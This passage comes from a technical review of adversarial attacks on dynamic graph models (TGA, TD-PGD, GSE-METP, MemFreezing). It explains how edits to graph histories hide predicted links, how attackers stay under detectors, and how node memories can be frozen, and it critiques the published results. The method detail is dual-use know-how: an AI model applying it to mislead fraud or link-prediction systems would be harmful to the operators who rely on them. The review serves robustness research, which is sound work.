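$$\ell = -(1-p)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A_t(i,k)} = 2(1-p)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial A_t(i,k)}$$

where $A_t(i,k)$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $k$ had a link in snapshot $t$ and 0 if they did not. Lowering $\ell$ lowers $p$. The factor $2(1-p)$ is the same for every past link, so the ranking of the links depends only on how strongly each one affects $p$.

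The greedy version of the attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the slope for every possible past link of node $i$ in every snapshot.
2. In each snapshot, shortlist the five links with the largest slopes, whether positive or negative.
3. Flip each shortlisted link in turn, adding it if it is absent and deleting it if it is present, and run the model on the result.
4. Keep the one change that lowers $p$ the most, then start again from the altered history.

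The attack stops when the model no longer predicts the target link or when it has made ten changes.

The attack uses a separate shortlist for each snapshot because slopes can be larger in some snapshots than in others. In the toy bank model, for example, the latest event has twice the slope of the one before it. A single ranking could fill up with links from one snapshot, and the attack would never test links from the others. Running the model in step 3 also protects against misleading slopes.

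### The limits of greedy choice

The best single change may not belong to the best pair. Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and three changes are available. Change X alone lowers $p$ to 0.6, while Y or Z alone lowers it to 0.7. X with either of the others gives 0.5, but Y and Z together give 0.3. A greedy attacker picks X first and ends at 0.5.

Chen and colleagues therefore also tried a traversal search, which keeps every shortlisted change at every step and picks the best sequence at the end. With five candidate changes in each of two snapshots, ten steps produce $10^{10}$ sequences for a single target link. The greedy version needs about 100 runs of the model.

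The published traversal results probably come from a shortened search. Stopping at the first success saves time when the attack can hide a link, but otherwise the search would have to try all ten billion sequences for that link. In an example from the Radoslaw network, seven greedy changes lowered the target's probability from 0.81 to 0.16, while seven changes found by traversal lowered it only to 0.19. A complete search would have tried the greedy sequence, so it could not have done worse.

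In that example, the greedy search mostly deleted links in recent snapshots, while the traversal search mostly added links in earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the traversal search's changes are easier to conceal, because people pay more attention to recent events.

### How well TGA worked

Chen and colleagues tested TGA on six networks. DDNE read two snapshots and predicted the next, and the attacker tried to hide 100 links. The table shows the results for the links to which DDNE assigned the highest probabilities. FGA is an earlier gradient attack that always changes the link with the largest slope overall. The average number of changes counts each failed attack as ten changes.

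| Network | Links hidden by random changes | Links hidden by FGA | Links hidden by greedy TGA | Average changes, TGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw emails | 0% | 86% | 95% | 7.3 |
| Democratic National Committee emails | 0% | 83% | 91% | 5.5 |
| Linux kernel mailing list | 0% | 68% | 77% | 5.3 |
| Enron emails | 2% | 77% | 82% | 4.7 |
| Serbian Wikipedia messages | 0% | 79% | 88% | 4.7 |
| Flickr friendships | 0% | 64% | 72% | 5.1 |

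Using gradients accounts for most of the effect. TGA's separate shortlists and trial runs add five to nine percentage points over FGA in this test, and at most five when the targets are links between well-connected nodes or links that bridge parts of the network. The traversal search hid at most two percentage points more of the target links than the greedy search in this test. Its largest advantage overall was on bridging links in the Wikipedia network, where it hid 82 percent and the greedy search hid 70 percent.

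The attack is slow on large networks. Greedy TGA took about a third of a second per link on Radoslaw and 36 seconds per link on Flickr, which has about 75,000 nodes.

TGA may not need exact gradients. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the gradients for 10 to 20 percent of the nodes, success rates stayed fairly stable, although on Flickr they fell sharply once the share reached 30 percent. This suggests that the attack might still work with gradients from a surrogate model, but the test is only a rough guide because a surrogate's errors are unlikely to be random.

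The paper also concludes that predictions further into the future are more vulnerable and that a longer history makes the model more robust, but its results don't clearly support either claim. On Enron, the attack's success rate rose from 82 percent for the next snapshot to 100 and 95 percent for the two after it, but on Wikipedia it fell from 88 to 64 and then 55 percent. When DDNE read more snapshots, the attack needed more changes but also succeeded more often.

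### TD-PGD: adjusting fractions of edges

TD-PGD looks for altered input snapshots that make the model as wrong as possible about chosen targets in the final snapshot, $T$:

$$\max_{A'_1,\dots,A'_{T-1}} \ell\big(f(A'_1,\dots,A'_{T-1}),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert A'_t-A_t\rVert_1 \le k_t$$

The model $f$ has fixed weights, and $y$ is the true outcome for the targets. The limit $k_t$ is, as described earlier, a fraction $\epsilon$ of the snapshot's natural change. In the experiments, the attacker may change only edges that touch the target, and the limit appears to count natural changes only to those edges. If so, at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attacker could make one edit for a target that gained or lost ten edges since the last snapshot.

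Edges are either present or absent, so gradient methods cannot adjust them gradually. TD-PGD gets round this by temporarily allowing fractional edits, a technique called relaxation. It gives each possible edit a score $s$ between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 adds three-tenths of an absent edge or removes three-tenths of an existing one. All scores start at 1, and each of 50 rounds moves them in the direction that increases the model's error.

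Such a step can push scores outside the range from 0 to 1 or make their total exceed the limit. The attack then replaces them with the closest permitted scores, which is the projection in projected gradient descent:

$$s_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(s_i-\mu\big)$$

Clipping turns negative scores into 0 and scores above 1 into 1. If the clipped scores add up to at most the limit $k_t$, $\mu$ is 0. Otherwise $\mu$ is the number that makes them add up to exactly $k_t$.

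Suppose three edits have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the limit is 1. The scores add up to 1.8, which is 0.8 over the limit, so the attack subtracts $\mu = 0.8/3$, or about 0.267, from each. The new scores are 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. If the last score were 0.1 instead, subtracting an equal share of the excess would make it negative. Clipping it to 0 would leave the other two adding up to 1.1, so $\mu$ has to rise to 0.25, which gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With thousands of scores, the attack finds $\mu$ by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

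Subtracting the same amount from every score removes weak edits and keeps strong ones. Scaling the first three scores down proportionally would have given 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, which leaves more of the budget on the weakest edit.

### From fractions to whole edges

After the last round, the attack treats each score as the probability of making that edit. It draws several random sets of edits, discards those that exceed the limit, and keeps the set that causes the largest error. With scores of 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033, about 41 percent of draws select only the first edit and 12 percent only the second. Another 24 percent select no edit, and 23 percent select two or more and exceed the limit. To guarantee at least one usable set, the attack first takes the edits with the highest scores.

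Rounding can lose much of what the search gained, because the model may respond to half an edge very differently from a whole one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that rounding may lead to poor choices. The problem also affects static graphs. For these, *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches directly over whole edges with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best sets of edits. This attack lowered accuracy by about 11 percent more, on average, than the best previous attack. A similar attack on snapshot models might do more harm than TD-PGD, so TD-PGD's results don't establish a worst case. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) still uses relaxation for evasion attacks on static graphs.

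Relaxation also makes the running time predictable. TD-PGD needs 50 gradient computations regardless of the budget, whereas a greedy attack needs at least one for every edit. On Reddit, the largest network tested, TD-PGD took about half as long as a version of TGA that followed the same limit. However, TD-PGD has to store a score for every possible edit. This is manageable for edges around one target, but an attack on the whole Reddit network would have to score more than a billion possible edges in each snapshot.

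### Does the rule preserve the network's evolution?

Sharma and colleagues argue that their limit keeps the network changing at close to its natural rate, which would make the attack hard to notice. Let $\bar d$ be the average number of changes per step before the attack and $\bar d'$ the average afterwards. Their theorem states that

$$|1-2\epsilon|\,\bar d \;\le\; \bar d' \;\le\; 2\epsilon\,\bar d+\beta$$

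where $\beta$ is twice the average number of edges in a snapshot.

In a network with 1,000 edges, of which 100 change at each step, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 gives a lower bound of 80 and an upper bound of $20 + 2{,}000 = 2{,}020$, about twenty times the natural rate of change. The upper bound excludes almost nothing, because an attacker who may add ten edges can produce snapshots of at most 1,010 edges, and two such snapshots differ in at most 2,020 places even if they share no edges.

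The bound is loose because the proof adds up the sizes of neighbouring snapshots instead of using the difference between them. The triangle inequality gives a much better one:

$$\lVert A'_t-A'_{t-1}\rVert \le \lVert A'_t-A_t\rVert+\lVert A_t-A_{t-1}\rVert+\lVert A_{t-1}-A'_{t-1}\rVert$$

In the example, the three terms on the right are at most 10, 100 and 10, so the average change after the attack lies between 80 and 120. The claim therefore holds reasonably well for small $\epsilon$, although the theorem as printed doesn't prove it.

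For large $\epsilon$, both the claim and the printed lower bound fail. If a network alternates between two states that differ in 100 edges, an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.9$ may make 90 edits to each snapshot. Fifty are enough to move every snapshot to the same halfway state, so the network no longer changes between steps, yet the printed bound requires at least 80 changes per step. The correct lower bound is $(1-2\epsilon)\,\bar d$, which drops to zero at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

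The number of changes can also spike in one week without the average showing it. Suppose 100 edges change in a busy week and only 5 in the next, again with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The attacker can add ten fake edges in the busy week but has no budget to repeat them in the quiet one. Their disappearance adds ten apparent changes, so the quiet week shows 15 instead of 5.

The paper's argument about detectors that raise an alarm above a fixed rate of change is also incomplete, because it relies on the lower bound, which can show that an alarm will sound but not that it won't. The triangle inequality gives the upper bound needed for the average rate. If the natural rate is 100 and the alarm threshold is 130, any $\epsilon$ below 0.15 keeps the average under the threshold.

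### Results on four datasets

Sharma and colleagues attacked DySAT, EvolveGCN-O and GC-LSTM on link prediction in three networks: Radoslaw, UCI (a message network with 1,900 users), and links between 35,000 Reddit communities. The table shows the fall in AUC at $\epsilon = 0.5$ as a share of its original value. The last column gives the lowest tested $\epsilon$ at which the attack made node embeddings change by unusual amounts between snapshots.

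| Network | Victim model | AUC without attack | Fall in AUC | Unusual changes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | DySAT | 0.74 | 47% | never |
| Radoslaw | EvolveGCN-O | 0.74 | 92% | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
| Radoslaw | GC-LSTM | 0.81 | 53% | $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
| UCI | DySAT | 0.95 | 4% | never |
| UCI | EvolveGCN-O | 0.87 | 96% | $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
| UCI | GC-LSTM | 0.97 | 16% | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
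| Reddit | DySAT | 0.95 | 23% | never |
| Reddit | EvolveGCN-O | 0.94 | 79% | $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
| Reddit | GC-LSTM | 0.94 | 16% | $\epsilon = 0.6$ |

A 96 percent fall would lower an AUC of 0.87 to about 0.03, and the model would then rank nearly every absent link above nearly every true one. This is possible because the attacker knows the right answer for each target.

According to the abstract, TD-PGD is up to four times as effective as other attacks. AUC cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so where the gap is fourfold, the weaker attack cut AUC by at most 25 percent. TD-PGD beat the other attacks in all but one of the nine combinations of model and dataset, GC-LSTM on Reddit.

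The adapted TGA was often the next best, but in many cases it did no better than random changes. This is surprising because in Chen and colleagues' main test, TGA hid most of its targets and random changes hid almost none. One possible reason is that Sharma and colleagues stopped the greedy search after 300 seconds per target. On Reddit, the search reached this limit at larger values of $\epsilon$, so it may not have used its whole budget. Some of TD-PGD's advantage there may therefore come from its speed.

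The results for EvolveGCN-O may have little to do with time. After training, the standard design carries no information from one graph to the next, so only edits to the last input snapshot could change the prediction, and the attack is equivalent to one on a static graph. Sharma and colleagues offer a different explanation for the model's weakness, which is that it is simpler than the other two. In these tests, all three models had to rely entirely on the edges, because the networks had no node attributes and the researchers supplied random ones. A model with informative attributes might be harder to mislead by changing edges.

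The fourth dataset, DBLP-5, tests node classification. It links 6,600 researchers who wrote papers together, and the model predicts which of five fields each one works in. For the best-connected researchers, TD-PGD cut EvolveGCN-O's accuracy by 30 percent, compared with 5 percent for the other attacks. This sixfold difference exceeds the fourfold one in the abstract. All the attacks had about the same small effect on DySAT.

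For randomly chosen researchers, no attack on the edges cut the accuracy of DySAT or EvolveGCN-O by more than 5 percent. These researchers had only about ten co-authors on average, so the rule allowed few edits. Changing their attributes, which come from the words in their papers, cut accuracy by about 30 percent for all three models. Edges seem to matter less than attributes in this task, so testing only attacks on edges would make the models look safer than they are.

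### The online version

Online TD-PGD has to edit each snapshot before the next one arrives. It cannot compute the error on the final snapshot, so it increases the error on the current step's prediction instead. The limit on edits applies unchanged, because it depends only on the current snapshot and the one before. If there were a single limit on total edits across all snapshots, an online attacker would also have to decide how many edits to save for later.

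The method comes from online convex optimisation, which guarantees that step-by-step choices do nearly as well as choices made with hindsight. The guarantee requires a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley), and the loss of a neural network isn't convex.

Against EvolveGCN-O on UCI, TD-PGD had up to five times the effect of the baselines. By the same reasoning as before, the weaker attack in that comparison cut AUC by at most 20 percent. The baselines were random edits and edits to the best-connected nodes. TGA was not among them because it needs the final loss. Online TD-PGD did almost as well as the offline version in this case, which is expected if EvolveGCN-O's predictions depend only on the last input snapshot. The online version did poorly against DySAT on Radoslaw and GC-LSTM on Reddit, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that the losses there were far from convex.

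### The detection test

The claim that the attack evades detection rests mainly on the embedding test described earlier. That test found a significant difference in 40 of 117 comparisons, including those where the attack was most successful. Against EvolveGCN-O, embeddings changed by unusual amounts on all three networks once $\epsilon$ reached 0.3, and the falls of 79 to 96 percent in the table occurred at 0.5. The best evidence that the attack can do damage without being detected is DySAT on Radoslaw, where AUC fell by 47 percent without a significant difference in embeddings, although that test compared only 13 snapshots.

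Sharma and colleagues also used NetWalk, a detector that clusters edge embeddings and flags edges far from any cluster. They tested only the Radoslaw and UCI datasets, and report significant differences in only five cases, all on Radoslaw and four of them with EvolveGCN-O. Their table has no result for EvolveGCN-O on UCI above $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the attack did the most damage.

Both tests compare averages before and after the attack, but a real detector flags individual outliers, and a few extreme edges can stand out even when the averages hardly differ. Sharma and colleagues also warn that their rule may not fool detectors based on how often edges occur, such as F-FADE.

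### Later comparisons

Later researchers have mostly tested TGA and TD-PGD as poisoning attacks. When Jeon and colleagues altered 30 percent of the training edges, MRR fell by an average of 21.1 percent under TGA and 22.1 percent under TD-PGD, compared with 14.7 percent under random changes. These similar results are weak evidence about evasion, and three of the four victim models were event-stream models, for which neither attack was designed. Budi and Amagasa attacked snapshot models under a simple limit on the number of edits and found a much larger gap. On UCI with EvolveGCN-O, TD-PGD and their variant of it cut AUC by more than 60 percent, while TGA cut it by less than 53 percent.

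Jeon and colleagues also criticise TGA for ignoring dependencies between snapshots. This is only partly fair, since TGA computes its gradients through the whole sequence and recomputes them after every change. But it has no rule about how its edits should look over time.

TD-PGD has such a rule, but it limits only the number of edits, so it would allow a fake edge to an account that has been inactive for a year. A simple check could catch that edge. The rules that Lee et al. and Pal et al. set for their attacks on event streams would forbid it.

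## What can an attacker do who can only query the model?

An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute the gradients that TGA and TD-PGD follow, but can still alter the input, check the new prediction and keep the changes that make it worse. SAC and GSE-METP, two attacks on snapshot models, automate this search with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In 2020, Fan and colleagues presented SAC as the "first practical black-box evasion attack" on link prediction in dynamic graphs. Li and colleagues considered SAC impractical, so they made almost the same claim for GSE-METP at the AAAI conference in 2025.

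### States, actions and rewards

In GSE-METP, the state is the altered sequence of ten input snapshots. An action names two pairs of nodes. It adds an edge between the first pair and deletes any edge between the second, in every snapshot:

$$\hat A_t[u,v]=1, \qquad \hat A_t[u',v']=0 \qquad \text{for } t=1,\dots,10$$

The agent submits the altered sequence to the victim model, receives the predicted edges of the eleventh snapshot, and compares them with the true ones. If $f_k$ is the F1 score before an action and $f_{k+1}$ the score after it, the reward is

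$$r_k = f_k - f_{k+1}$$

An action that lowers F1 from 0.95 to 0.94 therefore earns a reward of 0.01. Li and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward the agent for improving the predictions, but their description matches the version above.

Both attacks train two networks, an actor that picks the next action and a critic that estimates how much reward an action will bring. The critic learns from a stored record of earlier trials, so it can reuse the result of each query many times.

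The SAC attack learns with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for varied choices. The attack represents the state by ranking the nodes by degree (number of edges). Li and colleagues say SAC needs millions of queries, and they designed GSE-METP to avoid this.

### How GSE-METP saves queries

The first half of the name stands for graph sequential embedding, a compact description of the state. Ten adjacency matrices for Haggle, a network of contacts between 274 Bluetooth devices, have about 750,000 entries, too many for an agent to learn from in a few thousand trials. GSE starts by giving each node eight numbers. Four are random and help the agent tell nodes apart. The other four come from the unaltered sequence:

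$$d_0 = \mathbf{1}, \qquad d_1=\tilde A d_0, \qquad d_2=\tilde A^2 d_0, \qquad d_3=\tilde A^3 d_0$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the average of the ten adjacency matrices and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The entries of $d_1$ are the nodes' average degrees, while $d_2$ and $d_3$ count walks of two and three steps. These numbers form a table $F$ that stays fixed during the attack.

After each action, the agent computes $\hat A_t F$ for every snapshot, which sums each of the eight numbers separately over a node's current neighbours. One of these sums is the node's current degree. The sums of the random numbers depend on which neighbours the node has gained or lost. For Haggle, this reduces the description to 21,920 numbers, which a long short-term memory network then processes in time order and condenses further.

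The second half of the name, multi-environment training pipeline, means that one agent attacks ten sequences in turn, all from the same dataset and with the same victim model, and learns from the combined record. Each sequence has a query limit of 3,755 or 5,000, which allows five attempts at the full budget of 751 or 1,000 changes, with a query after every change. The agent can therefore learn from up to 37,550 or 50,000 queries in total.

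Li and colleagues also simplify the critic so that it estimates only an action's immediate reward, whereas a standard critic also counts the later rewards the action makes possible. They argue that the order of the changes doesn't matter, since the same set of changes produces the same final graph. But the value of one change can depend on the others, so the agent, which learns to be greedy, can miss good combinations, as the greedy version of TGA does.

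### Results

Li and colleagues attacked three victim models. DyGCN extends graph convolutions to changing graphs, ASTGCN is a traffic forecaster adapted to link prediction, and HTGN uses hyperbolic geometry to represent hierarchies. The datasets were Haggle, AS (a map of the networks that make up the internet), and a 1,000-person part of a Facebook friendship network. The table shows F1 scores, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

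| Victim and dataset | No attack | Random edits | SAC | GSE-METP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyGCN, Haggle | 0.993 | 0.898 | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| DyGCN, Facebook | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| DyGCN, AS | 0.899 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.857 |
| ASTGCN, Haggle | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| ASTGCN, Facebook | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.985 | 0.901 |
| ASTGCN, AS | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.826 | 0.802 |
| HTGN, Haggle | 0.975 | 0.808 | 0.960 | 0.742 |
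| HTGN, Facebook | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.915 | 0.849 |
| HTGN, AS | 0.867 | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.765 |

GSE-METP did the most damage of these three attacks in every row, but random edits did more than half as much on average, lowering F1 by 0.050 compared with 0.087 for GSE-METP. The largest drop was for HTGN on Haggle, where F1 fell by 0.234 under GSE-METP and by 0.167 under random edits. Some of the other margins are tiny, such as 0.003 for DyGCN on Facebook, and the paper gives no range of scores across repeated runs.

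The best evidence that the agent learns something useful comes from AS, the largest network. There GSE-METP caused falls three to ten times as large as random edits did, although none was larger than about 0.10.

Sharing experience across sequences seems essential to this. An agent that used the compact encoding but trained on each sequence separately did worse than random edits in four of the nine combinations. Giving SAC the shared experience made little difference, which suggests that its encoding of the state was the main obstacle.

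### Why random edits beat SAC

Random edits did more damage than SAC in six of the nine combinations. Li and colleagues traced the agent's choices on one Haggle sequence and found that SAC had settled on repeatedly adding an edge from node 0 to itself. One action changes the degrees of at most four nodes, so a ranking by degree hardly changes and the agent receives nearly the same state each time. They infer that a record full of near-identical states with large negative rewards pushes the actor towards extreme choices, namely the first or last node in the list.

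In the traced example, however, the victim is DyGCN, and SAC clearly beat random edits only against DyGCN on Haggle. The same failure may explain the six losses, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it in those cases. SAC also had to learn from a few thousand queries, far fewer than it was designed for, and on Haggle it became effective when the query limit was higher.

Li and colleagues contrast SAC's repetitive choices with the varied ones of GSE-METP, whose node numbers had variances between 4,388 and 7,405. They take this variety as a sign that the agent adapts to each state. But picking numbers at random from 274 nodes would give a variance of about 6,250, so variety alone isn't evidence of adaptation. GSE-METP also takes some actions at random to help it explore.

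### How large is a budget of 751?

The limit of 751 changes on Haggle is 2 percent of all possible pairs of devices. Most pairs never meet, so this percentage understates the size of the attack. The paper lists 12,584 "average edges" for Haggle, which would make the limit 6 percent of the edges, but the true share is probably far higher.

According to Netzschleuder's *Haggle human proximity network (2005)*, a catalogue entry for the dataset, only 41 of the 274 devices recorded contacts. That allows at most 10,373 different pairs, so no snapshot can contain 12,584 distinct edges. The figures for the other two datasets are also too high to be averages per snapshot. Li and colleagues list 97,779 edges for their part of the Facebook network, but *Social circles*, the data's source page in Stanford's SNAP collection, gives 88,234 for the whole network. For AS they list 141,845, but SNAP's *Autonomous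 systems AS-733* gives 13,895 for the largest snapshot.

The three listed figures are probably totals, because each divides exactly by 11, the number of snapshots in each sequence. Haggle would then have about 1,144 edges per snapshot, and 751 added edges would be about 66 percent of that. The share would be 11 percent for Facebook and 8 percent for AS.

Additions on this scale can do great damage without any cleverness. Suppose a model predicts that every edge present in all ten snapshots will appear again, and that it would otherwise get all 1,144 edges right. If the attacker adds 751 fake edges to every snapshot, the model predicts them too, and its score becomes

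$$F_1=\frac{2\times 1144}{2\times 1144+751}\approx 0.75$$

GSE-METP lowered HTGN's score to 0.742. The real victim models are more complicated than this one, and random edits left all three with higher scores. Still, a fake edge added throughout the history looks like a lasting connection, so a good forecasting model would be expected to predict it.

Deletions probably contribute little to the random baseline. A random pair of Haggle devices has only about a 3 percent chance of sharing an edge, so nearly all random deletions remove nothing. Random additions are often unrealistic. About 72 percent of possible pairs consist of two devices that recorded no contacts, so a contact between them could never appear in the data. A defender who knew how the data were collected could reject such edges immediately.

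### What the experiment gives the attacker

GSE-METP's reliance on the true next snapshot, which a live attacker doesn't have, is the easiest problem to fix. The traffic attack by Liu and colleagues replaces the unknown future with the model's own forecast, which cost it little. For link prediction, the attacker could save the victim's prediction $\hat E_0$ on the unaltered history and reward each action for moving later predictions $\hat E_k$ away from it:

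$$r_k = F_1(\hat E_k,\hat E_0)-F_1(\hat E_{k+1},\hat E_0)$$

When a model's normal F1 is 0.975, its predictions nearly match the truth, so using them in place of the truth should work nearly as well. Predictions would be a rougher guide for ASTGCN on AS, where the normal F1 is 0.830.

A more serious flaw is that Li and colleagues trained each victim on the same ten sequences they then attacked, so the correct answers were already in the model's training data. This could bias the results in either direction. A model that had memorised the answers might be unaffected by altered input, which could be why ASTGCN lost so little on Haggle. Or it might have fitted the training sequences so closely that any change disrupted its predictions. The researchers also trained the agent on the sequences used for its final scores, so those scores don't show how it would do on new ones.

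Li and colleagues made the Facebook and AS sequences by deleting edges at random, so these two datasets contain no real history and no pattern over time for the victim models to learn. The original Facebook data is a single static network, so they had to create a sequence artificially, but the AS data already include 733 real daily snapshots.

The attack also relies on retroactive edits, since every action rewrites all ten past snapshots. With each query, the agent submits a complete altered history and receives predictions for the whole network. It returns to the clean history at the start of each of its five attempts. A payment platform, however, keeps its own history and shows a customer only a few decisions, and the customer cannot undo a failed experiment. The attacker would need a separate interface to test changes before making them.

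### What a fairer test would require

GSE-METP is practical in that it finds damaging changes within a few thousand queries per sequence, which is an improvement on SAC. However, the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could use it against a deployed model.

A fairer test would split the data by time, as Liu and colleagues do, attack only sequences that come after the victim's training period, and forbid changes to past events. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) shows that a query-based attack can work under comparable limits, though on static graphs. Its attack, TIRBA, adds one fake node with one edge to the target and leaves existing records alone. The reward measures how far the victim's prediction moves from its initial one, so the attack never needs the true label. On Pubmed, a network of 19,717 scientific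 papers, TIRBA succeeded nearly 94 percent of the time.

The result may not apply to payments. Lan and Yuan's attack is allowed only one edge, which is fixed in advance, so it can vary only the fake node's features, of which a Pubmed node has 500. The attack also uses the victim model's prediction scores, which a payment platform could hide by returning only its decision.

The random baseline also needs a second version, in which a blind attacker makes 751 random changes without checking the result. Li and colleagues score every attack by the lowest F1 it reaches in any attempt, so their random edits also benefit from thousands of queries. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the damage depends on queries. Attackers who want to avoid queries can plan their changes on a surrogate, as *Blackknife* (2026) does for graphs with several types of edge.

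## Can one injection go on harming later predictions?

Real interactions keep arriving after an attack, and each one dilutes the effect of the attacker's injection. In the toy bank model, the effect of a fake payment on an account's memory halves with every later payment. An attacker could compensate by adding more fake events, but each one takes effort and gives the operator another chance to detect the attack. MemFreezing, which Dai and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, is instead designed to push node memories into a state that later events barely change.

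Another obstacle is that an attacker can't compute a change for a node that hasn't joined the graph yet. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues call the two problems "noise decaying" and "knowledge missing".

### How quickly other attacks fade

Dai and colleagues compared MemFreezing with three attacks designed for static graphs. FakeNode attaches fake nodes to the victims, TDGIA adds fake edges where the graph's structure is weak, and Meta-h picks edges with a heuristic instead of gradients. Each attack treated the graph at the start of the test period as fixed.

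TGN's normal accuracy at link prediction on Wikipedia was 0.93. It immediately fell to 0.81 under FakeNode, 0.77 under TDGIA and 0.90 under Meta-h. By step 25, it had recovered to 0.92 or 0.93 under all three. The size of the attacks doesn't explain why they faded, because TDGIA altered far more edges per victim than MemFreezing, which adds a single event. TDGIA's changes also stayed in the graph.

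Results on snapshot models hint more weakly at the same effect. TIDGA, Budi and Amagasa's attack that favours early edits, cut the AUC of GC-LSTM on the Radoslaw emails by 15.8 percent at the largest budget. TD-PGD, which has no preference for early edits, cut it slightly more. The effects of early edits have more time both to spread and to fade. But the edits were made before training, so this comparison can't measure how fast an injection fades in a deployed model.

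### Would a stuck memory do any harm?

An attacker can't directly maximise errors on future events without seeing them, so Dai and colleagues instead try to make node memories stop responding to events. To check whether this would hurt predictions, they held every node memory in TGN and JODIE at zero on the Wikipedia data. According to their slides, accuracy fell by more than 30 percent.

That experiment shows how much the models rely on memory, but setting every memory to zero does more than stop updates. It also erases the information stored about each node and makes all the nodes look alike. Freezing each node's memory at its last true value would have kept a record of the node's past, which would have separated the harm of stale information from the harm of lost information.

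Stable memories often go with accurate predictions. In RAFT, a later training study with the same first author, Dai and colleagues called a memory stable if its latest update barely changed its direction. When they trained TGN on Wikipedia edits, the average loss on real interactions was 0.067 if both nodes had stable memories and 0.277 otherwise. For example, a user who always edits the same page has a stable memory and is easy to predict. An attacker therefore has to make a memory uninformative as well as stable to do harm.

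### What a node can keep by itself

Let $z$ be the share of the old memory that a GRU update keeps, which is $1-g$ in the notation used earlier. The model computes it as

$$z=\sigma\big(W_s s+W_m m+b\big)$$

where $s$ is the old memory, $m$ is the incoming message, and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training fixes the weights $W_s$ and $W_m$ and the constant $b$. If the attacker could find a memory $s$ that made $z$ nearly 1 in every entry, later messages would hardly matter.

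Dai and colleagues estimate the best an attacker could do with $s$ alone. The entries of a memory lie between -1 and 1, so a memory with $M$ entries has length at most $\sqrt M$. $W_s$ can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, which is usually about 2. The product therefore has length at most about $2\sqrt M$, or 2 per entry if spread evenly. Since $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, a node could keep about 88 percent of its memory at each update.

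A trained model falls well short of this because no single memory maximizes every entry at once. For TGN trained on Wikipedia, the best memory Dai and colleagues found gave an average $z$ of 0.64. When they simulated updates starting from that memory, its direction still changed.

### How neighbours help

Neighbours with similar memories can keep one another stable. Suppose that in the toy bank model the value of a payment is the other party's memory, so two accounts that deal with each other both move to the average of their memories. An attacker has pushed account A's memory to 0.1. A then receives three payments from suspicious accounts with memories of 0.9. In one case, A deals with no other accounts. In the other, A deals with accounts B and C, which also start at 0.1, after each suspicious payment.

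| After suspicious payment | A's memory without support | A's memory with support, after dealing with B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

With support from B and C, A exceeds the bank's threshold of 0.5 only briefly. The second and third suspicious payments raise its memory to 0.55 and 0.61, and its dealings with B and C then bring it back below 0.5. This support weakens over time because B and C take on part of each disturbance. The attack also spreads to the first suspicious account, which drops from 0.9 to 0.5 when it deals with A, so it loses its flag.

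In a GRU, support also raises the share of memory that each update keeps. A message contains the memories of both parties, so when these match, the message pushes $z$ in the same direction as the node's own memory does. Let $\varepsilon$ run from 0, when incoming messages contain no support, to 1, when they all come from supporters. If the weights are random and independent, the estimate becomes

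$$z\approx\sigma\Big(2\sqrt{1+2\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

The next table shows what this would mean over 15 updates if $z$ stayed constant. It uses the values of $z$ that Dai and colleagues report, although the formula gives 0.97 for the last row.

| Case | Share kept per update | Share left after 15 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No support, best memory in the trained model | 0.64 | 0.1% |
| No support, theoretical limit | 0.88 | 15% |
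| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0.92 | 29% |
| $\varepsilon=0.75$ | 0.94 | 40% |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 0.96 | 54% |

The values for supported nodes are theoretical and have no matching measurement in the trained model. If full support raised the input to the trained model's gate by the same factor of $\sqrt3$, the average $z$ would rise only from 0.64 to about 0.73, and about 1 percent of the earlier memory would remain after 15 updates. The gate alone therefore can't explain why memories stay frozen in practice.

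The more important reason is probably that the frozen state is a fixed point of the update. If the new memory that the GRU proposes (the candidate) equals the old memory, the memory stays the same whatever the value of $z$. Messages from neighbours in a matching state can produce such a candidate. The gate determines how far a message from any other node moves the memory away from this point.

This argument assumes that supporters keep sending messages. In the attack's illustration, a victim interacts with a new node and receives its supporter's message in the same update. In the standard TGN of Rossi and colleagues, an event sends messages only to the two nodes involved, so a supporter would help only when it interacted with the victim again. That happens often on Wikipedia, where editors tend to return to the same pages. In the song-listening data, listeners seldom play the same song twice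 in a row, so more outside messages would probably arrive between those from a supporter. Dai and colleagues didn't test the attack on that data.

### The attack in five steps

The attack relies on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

1. **Choose the victims.** A third of the budget goes to root nodes, the nodes with the most connections. The rest goes to supporters, the two best-connected neighbours of each root. On Wikipedia, a budget of 5 percent of the nodes gives about 150 groups of three.

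2. **Find a stable memory for each victim.** The attacker simulates repeated updates in which the members of a group exchange messages only with one another. This continues until an update leaves the memory with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to its previous value, or until the attack reaches a maximum number of repeats. The result is the node's ideal frozen state, $s^*$. The test is fairly loose, because a similarity of 0.9 still allows a turn of about 26 degrees per update.

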